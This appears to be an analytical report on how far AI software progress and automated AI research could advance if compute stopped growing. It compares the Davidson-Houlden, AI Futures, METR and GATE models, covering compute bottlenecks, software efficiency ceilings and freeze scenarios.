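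Davidson's last argument about σ works backwards from the speed limit. After thinking through what a laboratory could do with abundant talent, and discussing it with AI researchers, he finds a limit below 10 times the current pace implausible, which counts against any ρ below about −0.3. He finds a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible, which counts less strongly against any ρ below −0.2. However, the two sides disagree about the speed limit itself, so this argument will persuade only people who already share his view of laboratories. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

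### Replies about the formula

Other replies give reasons to doubt that a constant-elasticity function of labour and compute describes AI research at all, so they would apply whatever the value of σ.

Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude, and small differences within the observed range become huge outside it. With equal weights, doubling labour on fixed compute raises output by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 38% if it is −0.4. These differences are too small to detect in most datasets, but the corresponding limits on output, as multiples of its starting level, are infinity, 32 and 5.7. This reply therefore weakens the evidence for a low speed limit and the evidence for no limit equally.

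A more damaging reply is that the formula may be wrong to use compute as an input instead of the number of experiments. Researchers need experiments, and software progress reduces the compute each one takes. The number of experiments then grows along with research labor during an explosion, even if the stock of chips is fixed.

In the Davidson-Houlden model, training efficiency doubles once every two doublings of software. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, and ρ is −0.2. On the first day, a 1% improvement in software then raises research input by about 0.6%, compared with 0.2% when the number of experiments stays fixed. At the median λ and β, this raises r from 0.49 to about 1.4, so progress speeds up from the start even though σ is below 1.

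Sceptics can answer, as Whitfill and Wu's second version implies, that what counts is the number of frontier-scale experiments, which better algorithms don't raise. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer frontier-scale experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This historical argument is weaker for a single laboratory. As one reader of the Forethought analysis pointed out, a company that spends 100 times as much on each model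 can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so run as many as before. The number of researchers was also growing, which could have hidden the effect of a compute shortage.

Davidson also argues that the formula treats research as limited by its most constrained part, when a laboratory needs just one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. It might improve scaffolding, for example, or collect data from models in use. Chan and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could get around a bottleneck by using methods that rely less on compute or by making algorithmic progress without experiments. If each route has its own σ, AI researchers will move to the one with the highest. It is unclear how much progress that route would allow, because a method that needs little compute may run out of improvements early.

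Another reader objected that the formula gives an absurd result for a laboratory with almost no compute. The reader imagined a company with today's research staff whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that replacing the abacus with modern chips would make research less than six times faster, because it limits the gain from extra compute in the same way as the gain from extra labour.

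Davidson replied that equal weights make sense only for a laboratory that is short of both inputs. Today's laboratories seem to be short of both, since they pay very high salaries while their researchers ask for more compute. At the abacus company, compute would be the only scarce input. Its weight would be close to 1, so the formula would allow enormous gains from better chips.

The objection is stronger when applied to history. The reader estimates that over 13 years, compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold and research labour only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two are in balance today, compute must have been so scarce 13 years ago that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research output by only about 1%. Davidson found this argument compelling and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2, at least where the input is raw compute. The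 argument is weaker for frontier-scale experiments, because he guesses that their number has changed little over the past decade.

Someone else in the discussion added that prices complicate the historical argument, because compute also became vastly cheaper relative to labour. Laboratories would therefore have bought much more of it even if it were a fairly poor substitute for people. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in quantities with the change in prices, as Whitfill and Wu did.

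Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says the value of 0 assumed in Forethought's earlier report on software intelligence explosions was probably a bit too high. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone improves effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. The simple calculation that ignores feedback gives about 42% when applied to the Davidson-Houlden simulation's range of initial speed-ups, just above the top of his range.

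Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of five OOMs in a year. He told a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter that he cares less about whether compute will be a bottleneck than about how much it will matter. The two authors' overall probabilities differ less than their arguments suggest.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think further modelling of existing data will add little, and that the debate now needs experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many software improvements they find. Random assignment would remove a problem with data from AI labs, which is that the companies with the most compute also tend to attract the best staff.

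The compute budgets would have to differ enormously to distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights, the formula predicts that a group with a tenth of the usual compute produces 32% as much research as usual if ρ is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 24% if it is −0.4. Differences between individual researchers could easily hide gaps of that size. With a thousandth of the usual compute, the predictions are proportionally much further apart, at 3.2%, 1.0% and 0.5%, but the group might produce too little research to measure.

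Another proposal is to test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. This bears on the dispute over frontier-scale experiments because, if small runs reliably identify the best methods, a laboratory could keep making discoveries on fixed chips by doing more small runs. Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much software progress comes from better data, because they would consider an explosion less likely if most of it did.

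None of these proposals seems to have led to published results on how far compute limits research. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ, and Ho's later article for Epoch AI still listed the effect of compute shortages on researchers as an open problem. Gundlach and colleagues came closest to the scaling test with their retraining experiments, which compared methods at several sizes. But their largest runs used about 10^18 operations, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23.

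Cost is the main obstacle to measuring σ. Testing whether a method works at the scale of the newest models takes as much compute as training one, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies already divide compute among their research teams, so they could learn a good deal about σ by randomising part of the allocation and recording what each team found.

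## Where software progress levels off

A shortage of experiments can slow software progress on fixed chips. Progress also slows when r is below 1, or when software approaches its effective limits, where nobody could make it more efficient on the same hardware.

Only the effective limits stop software progress. With r below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop. When too few experiments can be run, research effort cannot rise above some multiple of its old level, and progress continues but slows as the remaining problems get harder. The effective limits depend on the chips, and Davidson and colleagues expect that more or better chips would allow further software improvements even after software had levelled off on the old ones.

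In the median run of the Davidson and Houlden simulation, r falls below 1 after about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software progress, about nine OOMs short of the limits. Experiments never cap the pace in that simulation. With the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett cite in their Epoch AI article, scarce compute ends the acceleration first, within one OOM. The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use has no ceiling and no limit on experiments, so only a low r can slow it.

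The distance to the limits still matters in the Davidson-Houlden model, because it determines how fast r falls.

### From full automation to the human brain

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two parts, measured in training efficiency. The first part compares AI with human learning. They assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) takes 10^24 operations. They also assume that a laboratory trains the first fully automated researcher with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest laboratory to be able to use by the end of the decade. If an operation is equally useful for research in a brain and on a chip, the AI needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job, which leaves room for four orders of magnitude of improvement.

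The assumption of equal usefulness fits Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation. A three-month training run of 10^28 operations uses about 10^21 operations a second, enough to run the equivalent of a million brains. For a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, that is about 1,000 AI workers per researcher, close to the 900-fold increase in labour that the simulation starts with. The inputs are therefore consistent with one another, but nobody has measured them. Davidson and Houlden widen their estimate of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six.

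Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, and so assumes ten times as much training compute, which raises the first part of the estimate to five OOMs. For the rest it uses Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 OOMs, giving a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The two estimates are close largely because both include this range, which is their most uncertain part.

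The first part also depends on how a laboratory reaches full automation. If better software lets it get there with 10^27 operations, only three OOMs separate its AI from human learning, because the laboratory has already gained the fourth from that software.

### Beyond the brain

The second part lists ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do.

| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency | OOMs |
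|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Fewer physical constraints than the brain | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
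| Total | | 4 to 14 |

Some of these gains can be roughly calculated. A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day learning material relevant to the job, while an AI can train on such material around the clock, so the gain is at least threefold. For differences between people, Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling the brain's computation adds about 30 IQ points. They think the best existing mutations and more changes of the same kind might provide an extra 100 points, which would then be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation.

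The other items are closer to pure guesses. Good teachers can make human learning much more efficient, and AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours, whereas AI training can update a whole network at once. But chips have their own constraints, such as access to memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and software together, whereas a laboratory with frozen hardware can change only the software.

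The learning algorithm encoded in the human genome can be no larger than about 10^9 bits, and AI could write far more complicated ones. Copies of an AI could also coordinate by sharing their internal states directly, while people have to use language.

Adding the first part's 2 to 6 OOMs to this list gives a range of 6 to 20. Davidson and Houlden cut the list's upper estimate from 14 to 10 because they think 14 is extremely high and that they may have counted some gains twice. For example, an AI that can update its whole network at once already has part of a better learning algorithm. The cut brings the total to 6 to 16.

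The first version of the paper gave the list's upper total as 12 OOMs. A reader added up the items and got 14, and Davidson corrected the total but left the reduced figure at 10. This doubled the cut from two OOMs to four, without any new argument for it.

A statistical argument supports an upper limit of 10 OOMs, although the paper does not make it. The seven items add up to 14 only if every one is at the top of its range. If the items are independent and every value within a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, their total has a 90% chance of falling between about 7 and 11 OOMs and about a 25% chance of exceeding 10. But the same reasoning would also raise the bottom of the range, which Davidson and Houlden left at 4. The midpoints of the seven items add up to 9, while the midpoint of the range from 4 to 10 is 7. Cutting only the top therefore lowers the median ceiling from 13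 to 11 OOMs, and overlap between the items has to justify the whole reduction.

### Is the brain undertrained?

More training data is the largest item on the list and accounts for five of the 14 orders of magnitude at the upper end of the range. The estimate relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022. They describe how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The best division is about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per model parameter.

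Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 in total. Under the Chinchilla rule, a learner of that size should see 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take a person more than 60 million years at that rate. A much smaller model trained on more data could then match the brain with far less computation. Davidson and Houlden estimated the reduction from a graph at more than five orders of magnitude, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated 4.5 using code he wrote.

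Reducing 10^24 operations by 4.5 OOMs leaves about 3 × 10^19, enough to train a model with about half a billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is a third as many parameters as GPT-2 had in 2019. Taken literally, the scaling laws imply that a model smaller than GPT-2 could perform as well as a human brain. No such model comes close, so people must learn much more from each data point than the laws allow. DeepMind derived the laws from transformers trained on text, and nobody knows the equivalent curve for a brain.

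The saving is also sensitive to the assumption that people take in one data point per second. Rough arithmetic with DeepMind's published formula gives a saving of nearly five orders of magnitude at one data point per second, about three at ten, and little more than one at a hundred. People may well take in more than one token's worth of information each second.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different, so their range for this item starts at one OOM. They still find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, since no animal lives long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. That is a good reason to expect some gain from more data, but it doesn't indicate how large the gain would be. Setting this item alone to one OOM would lower the upper end of the list's total from 14 OOMs to 10.

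### Is the ceiling higher or lower?

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that even their reduced range is open to doubt because nobody has seen efficiency gains this large. They cite an Epoch AI finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance fell by two OOMs in three years, and they cite no example of a much larger gain over any period. Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of just under four OOMs between 2012 and 2023, while reaching the median ceiling would require 11.

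However, these measurements track how little compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden's OOMs describe how much better a model could get with fixed training compute, which is also what matters for a laboratory with frozen hardware. The difference is large at the top of their range, 16 OOMs. Training an automated researcher with 16 OOMs less compute would mean using 10^12 operations, which the brain performs in a thousandth of a second. Nobody expects that to be possible, but this limit would not rule out an equivalent gain in performance with fixed compute.

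When a reader raised this point, Davidson agreed that it weakened the argument from history. He knew of no data on gains in performance at fixed compute, but suggested that researchers could get some by training the best model they can today with GPT-2's compute, then estimating how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match its performance.

The same reader offered transistors as a precedent, since their cost fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors started far behind what evolution had produced. He estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six OOMs below Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. That gap is within the range of 4 to 10 OOMs that he and Houlden use for software, but energy efficiency and learning efficiency need not have similar limits.

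No known physical law sets a useful limit on learning efficiency. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, but how good it is remains unknown. One reader therefore saw no reason for the estimated ranges to stop where they do. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain and had others review the results. He and Houlden accept that some items, including better learning algorithms, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. Davidson also thinks a week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

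A higher ceiling on software progress most affects the probability of the most extreme outcomes. Adding six orders of magnitude to the top of Davidson's range raises the probability of 15 years of progress within four months from about zero to about 10%.

Others think software is already close to its limits. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that programmers such as the video game developer John Carmack quickly reached the software frontier for each new generation of hardware. If AI researchers did the same, they would have little left to discover once hardware was frozen. But the Epoch AI figures for GPT-2 are evidence against this. If researchers could later match its performance with a hundredth of the computation, its developers were at least two OOMs from the frontier.

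Erdil and Barnett's estimate of less than one OOM covers only the progress made while software is accelerating, and is not a limit on how good software could become. In their Epoch AI article, the acceleration lasts until the shortage of compute forces people or machines to do the physical work of obtaining more chips. With hardware frozen, no more chips can be obtained, so software would keep improving at a declining pace. Rough arithmetic with the Davidson-Houlden equations gives about two OOMs of progress in ten years and three in thirty, using Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.7, median values for the other inputs and no ceiling on software. The median Davidson-Houlden run reaches about eight OOMs in thirty years. If Erdil and Barnett are right about compute, whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away would make little difference for decades.

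### How returns fall on the way to the ceiling

In the Davidson-Houlden model, r falls linearly to zero as software approaches its ceiling, so it is half its starting value when software has covered half the orders of magnitude to that ceiling.

Since r has to pass 1 on its way to zero, acceleration always ends before software reaches the ceiling. It ends when software has covered this share of the distance:

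share covered = 1 − 1/(starting r)

| Starting r | Share of the distance covered | OOMs, if the ceiling is 6 away | OOMs, if it is 11 away | OOMs, if it is 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

After that, progress slows gradually at first and then sharply. At the median p of 0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last when r is 0.5, 87% longer when r is 0.25, and 6.5 times as long when r is 0.1.

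Nobody has evidence that returns would fall in a straight line, and rough arithmetic with the other inputs at their medians shows how much depends on it:

| How r changes after automation | OOMs of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.2 until one OOM from the ceiling, then falls to zero | 11 |
| Falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling | 4.4 |
| Falls in a straight line to zero after three OOMs | 2.4 |
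| Stays at 1.2 for one OOM, then drops to 0.3 | 1.8 |

If returns hold up, software reaches the ceiling in about ten and a half months. Near the end it doubles every 17 hours, equivalent to effective compute doubling about every two days. Davidson and colleagues estimate a theoretical maximum of one doubling of effective compute every day or so, and they expect that technical limitations or human bottlenecks could keep progress well below it. The time needed to train new models would probably limit progress first. The straight line therefore stands in for several obstacles that the simulation leaves out, which justifies it better than any evidence about returns near the ceiling.

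Davidson and colleagues also consider an early collapse fairly plausible. In their "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude of progress. Fast progress resumes only later, through better chips and more chip factories, so it would not resume with hardware frozen. In their "rapid" scenario, software alone delivers at least six orders of magnitude.

The first three OOMs depend much less on whether r stays constant. They take about six months if r stays at 1.2, and about seven if it falls in a straight line towards the median ceiling. The decline also matters little if r starts well below 1. If r starts at 0.6, keeping it constant raises the first year's progress only from 1.5 to 1.6 OOMs.

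Davidson and Houlden also used the straight line to get their median starting r of 1.2. They assumed the limits were about ten OOMs away and subtracted 0.5 from 1.7. The same calculation gives a starting r of about 1.45 if the limits are 20 OOMs away, and 0.85 if they are six OOMs away, in which case progress slows from the start. If returns hold up until the last OOM, no subtraction is needed and r starts at 1.7. The simulation leaves out this connection because it draws r and the distance to the ceiling independently. Anyone who changes the ceiling in the model should therefore move the starting r in the same direction.

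## Stopping compute growth before AI research is automated

The limits of software progress matter most once AI does all the research. If compute growth stops earlier, the first question is how long AI will take to replace human researchers. The AI Futures Model tracks training compute, experiment compute and human staff separately, so a user can stop growth in any of them and see when the model projects each milestone.

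### How the AI Futures Model works

The model begins with coding. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and human coders move to the tasks that remain. Extra work on one task barely makes up for a shortage on another, so the tasks left to humans limit progress on the whole project. The model takes the square root of total coding labour to allow for duplicated work, so 100 times as much labour counts as only ten times as much.

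The next step combines coding labour with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, the rate at which a laboratory can run experiments. It uses the constant-elasticity formula from the debate about scarce compute, with ρ at about −0.15.

A laboratory also needs research taste to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the same experiment is worth 3.7 times as much when the better researcher runs it. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses.

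Three equations (leaving out constants) complete the loop:

```
research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
yearly gain in software = research effort × software^(1 − β)
effective compute = training compute × software
```

Higher effective compute then makes AI better at both coding and taste. A hardware freeze affects this loop by stopping the growth of both experiment compute and training compute.

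The AI Futures Project counts a system as an Automated Coder if it could replace all the human coders at a present-day laboratory, using 5% of the laboratory's compute, without slowing the work. The team estimates how much effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. After that milestone, the outcome depends mainly on research taste, because coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold if experiment compute is fixed. The team's 90% interval for this cap is 2-fold to about 200-fold.

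The 15-fold cap applies to experiment throughput, which the model then multiplies by taste, the skill of choosing experiments. AI with superhuman taste could therefore raise research effort well beyond 15-fold on the same chips. As a result, the model allows more software progress during a freeze than a formula that caps all research labour together, including the choice of experiments.

### When taste alone can sustain acceleration

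Suppose AI does all the coding, extra coding labour no longer helps, and the stock of chips is fixed. Only better taste can then raise research effort. Let m be the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. Since effective compute grows only through software, the growth rate of software is proportional to software^(m − β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this case a taste-only singularity.

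At the team's median values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so progress slows. The team reports that each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. Each of those doublings requires about four doublings of software, and each software doubling takes only about 5% longer than the one before. The ratio of m to β, which plays the role of r in the Davidson-Houlden model, is 0.79, compared with their median r of 1.2.

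The median estimate therefore implies that progress slows gradually, though it is fairly close to the threshold for acceleration. In 38% of the team's simulations, m is greater than β and progress accelerates, compared with 58% of the Davidson-Houlden simulations. The AI Futures Project's calculation ignores the limits of intelligence, which the group says usually slow the approach to superintelligence only a little.

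An m of 0.248 means that ten times the effective compute improves taste by about 77%. AI would need about 2.3 OOMs more effective compute to go from a median researcher's taste to a top researcher's. On frozen chips, software would have to become about 200 times more efficient to supply all of that.

The evidence for m is thin. The team estimated m from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. A survey of 12 people supports the assumption that taste improves at a steady rate within the human range, but it is weak evidence about AI beyond that range. The rule implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments worth nearly 50 times as much. One reader of the model doubted that anyone knows whether this is true.

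A more important objection for a hardware freeze is that the model makes taste depend on effective compute, whereas people acquire much of their taste by running experiments. Old lessons also lose value as research moves on. If AI learns taste the same way, a shortage of experiments would slow improvements in taste as well as reduce throughput, and m would be lower on frozen chips than the team assumes.

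### Freezes in 2027 and 2029

In 2026, a member of the model's team posted two runs in an online discussion in which training and experiment compute stop growing on a chosen date. The runs were informal, used an unreleased version of the model's website, and are not part of its published forecast. They use the parameter values that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, considers most likely.

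| Compute growth | Automated Coder arrives | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The 2027 freeze delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, and the 2029 freeze by about one. The wait, counted from the day of the freeze, is four times as long as it would be without a freeze in 2027, and less than twice as long in 2029. After two more years of growth, the laboratory has more chips and better AI, and is much closer to the milestone when growth stops.

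The 2029 freeze still triples the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Without a freeze, compute would have kept growing during that time, and the laboratory's AI coders would have had more experiments to run. The team member thought the true slowdown was probably somewhat larger, because the model leaves out how AI would help design better chips, which would speed up progress only if there were no freeze.

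An early freeze also slows the later stage. The Automated Coder requires the same effective compute in every run, so a laboratory with fewer chips needs better software to reach it. Under the team's projected growth rates, freezing in 2027 instead of 2029 leaves about a sixth of the experiment and training compute. The team estimates that cutting experiment compute to a sixth halves research effort. Software must also be six times better to make up for the missing training compute, which at the median β reduces the growth from each unit of research effort by 43%. Together, these effects suggest that when the Automated Coder arrived, software would be improving at roughly little more than a quarter of the pace it would have after a 2029 freeze.

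### Why the slowdown builds up over years

The team member also worked through a simplified estimate by hand. It starts with how much each input contributes to the growth of research effort:

- Ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the team expects this to fall to twofold by 2030. It therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 each year.
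- A hundred times the human coding labour gives about twice the research effort, which the estimate raises to three times to allow for extra researchers. Staff numbers are growing about twofold a year, falling to 1.5-fold by 2030, so they raise research effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

If compute raises research effort by a factor of 1.4 and people raise it by a factor of 1.15, compute accounts for log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15), or about 70%, of the growth in research effort. If the allowance for labour had stayed at two instead of increasing to three, compute's share would be closer to 80%. With equal weights on labour and compute, as in the Davidson-Houlden model, it would be about 60%.

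After a freeze begins, research effort keeps growing, but only 30% as fast as before. The gap between this effort and what it would have been without a freeze widens over time, though hiring continues to add a little. Slower progress also uses up the easier improvements less quickly, which partly offsets the slowdown. Solving the model's software equation with these growth rates and no automation gives the following path.

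| Years since compute growth stopped | Software's growth rate, relative to a world without a freeze |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 36% |
| Eventually | 30% |

Over 12 years, software improves on average at about half its old rate. This agrees with the team member's own reading of a rough curve drawn by an AI system and labelled in the post as possibly wrong.

The freeze also stops growth in training compute, which had supplied about half of AI progress. Software supplied the other half, and its progress slows to half its former rate, so AI overall advances at about a quarter of its original pace. If the freeze begins at the start of 2027, the laboratory takes twelve years to make the progress that would otherwise have taken about three, and it reaches the Automated Coder in 2039.

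The same arithmetic works less well for the later freeze. It gives more than three years from the start of 2029 to the Automated Coder, whereas the full model gives 2.2 years. Automation probably explains much of the difference. By 2029 AI does more of the coding, so better software adds to the workforce as well as to effective compute. As coding labour becomes plentiful, though, experiments become the scarcer input and the 15-fold cap starts to matter. The arithmetic omits both effects, which the team member guessed roughly cancel for the 2027 freeze.

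### How far to rely on the freeze runs

Each date comes from a single run, with no range, and Kokotajlo's parameters produce faster progress than those of his colleague Eli Lifland. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence even while compute keeps growing. It would presumably take longer if compute were frozen.

The dates also depend on how quickly time horizons grow as effective compute rises. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, criticises the AI Futures Model on this point. Changing one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the projected date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a bigger shift than the 2027 freeze causes. The ratio between frozen and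 unfrozen runs may be more reliable than the dates, but it also depends on how far away the milestone is when growth stops.

The team has also come to expect superintelligence sooner. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, it would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, a year earlier than in the unfrozen run. If the Automated Coder also arrives sooner than that run assumes, freezing compute in 2027 would cause a shorter delay, closer to that of the 2029 freeze. The governments in the scenario delay superintelligence until 2040, but the team presents this ten-year delay as a recommendation, not as an estimate of what a hardware freeze would do.

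The model divides compute between uses in fixed shares, so a laboratory with frozen hardware cannot move chips from experiments to training, as real laboratories can. Epoch AI expects that, even if growth in their total compute slows, real laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share. They may have plenty of room to do this, since by one estimate final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

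A lab that raised the training share from 10% to 50% would have five times the training compute. Its experiment compute would fall by 44%, which the team estimates would reduce research effort by about a fifth. The lab could make this shift only once, but the gain would replace more than a year of lost growth in training compute. The freeze runs therefore probably overstate the slowdown in the first few years.

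Like Davidson, Lifland thinks a laboratory with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments, which the model leaves out.

Software progress could instead slow more than the freeze runs suggest, because it may depend on growing hardware. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to methods that help more in larger training runs. The AI Futures Model reduces software progress in a freeze because the laboratory runs fewer experiments than it otherwise would, but it makes no separate deduction for the lost benefits of scale.

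### Slower compute growth without a freeze

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects the effect of slower compute growth before full automation. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour, so software growth settles at a fixed multiple of compute growth. The growth rates of effective compute and the time horizon are then also proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

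Delays are longer for more demanding milestones. In the scenario based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The milestone of completing month-long tasks is delayed by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80% reliability, because more of the progress towards the 80% milestone falls in the slow period.

The paper's main empirical test compares differently sized models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect training compute. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope explains 91% of the variation in time horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark. This supports the assumption that time horizons rise steadily with training compute. The comparison does not test the assumption that research depends on experiments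 alone, which is what makes compute growth so important. The paper acknowledges that it rules out a software-only explosion from the start.

Under the paper's formula, time horizons would stop growing if compute growth fell to zero. But the formula assumes that software growth has already settled at its long-run rate, which would take a very long time in a freeze. Under the underlying research equation, software would keep improving, but at a declining pace. Using the paper's estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and the AI Futures Model's β, rough arithmetic gives a 160-fold gain over ten frozen years, compared with about 280,000-fold if the 3.5-fold annual rate continued.

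METR's simpler model keeps labour as an input. It replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight and does not use time horizons. AI automates a growing fraction f of research tasks but never all of them, and people divide their time among the rest. If f is 90%, people can give each remaining task ten times as much attention. Software then improves according to

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

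where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are the weights on labour and compute. Labour gets only 12% to 35% of the combined weight. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. Compute grows throughout, 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, so this is not a freeze either.

In a rough calculation using METR's equations and the midpoints of its parameter ranges, automation reaches 99% at about the start of 2033 if compute grows as METR assumes. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, when automation is at 59%, automation reaches about 87% in 2037 and 91% in 2047. Even with β at the bottom of METR's range, which makes continued progress easiest, automation under this freeze does not reach 99% until the mid-2040s.

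This freeze slows progress much more than the one in the AI Futures Model, mainly because automation does little to make up for the missing chips. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies effective labour tenfold, but with a midpoint α of about 0.2, research gets only 1.6 times faster. METR's model also leaves out full automation and superhuman research taste, which allow progress to continue on fixed hardware in the AI Futures Model. Kwa left both out as conservative assumptions while compute was growing, but in a freeze these omissions determine the result.

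### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 Open Philanthropy framework, puts four orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. In the model, a company's effective compute is the product of its software quality, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the dollars it spends. A hardware freeze would hold the last two constant.

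In Davidson's simplest calculation, with growing compute but no AI automation, effective compute grows by an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing the four OOMs takes eight years. Software was doubling about once a year, or 0.3 OOMs. If only software had grown, at the same rate, the crossing would have taken about 13 years.

That figure leaves out AI's help with research and the effect of missing experiments. With a more careful treatment of human investment, automation shortens the crossing in Davidson's model from 12 years to five. But it does so by speeding up hardware research and spending as well as software, so a freeze would remove part of that gain.

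GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, extends the same approach and also tracks how AI affects the wider economy. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters put human-level AI in 2034. Like Davidson's model, GATE includes hardware research as a source of progress, so this date does not apply if hardware is frozen. According to the AI Futures Project, neither model's creators claim to have designed it to simulate the period after full automation well.

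### How strong the loop is now

How much an early freeze slows progress depends on how much AI already speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate this from current data. Their baseline model holds compute and human labour fixed, then tests whether better AI speeds up algorithmic research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

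- The return to research, r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so this is about 1.
- The response of research effort to AI capabilities.
- The response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5 on the scale they use.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as fast as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort.

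Cunningham and colleagues then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold over the same period.

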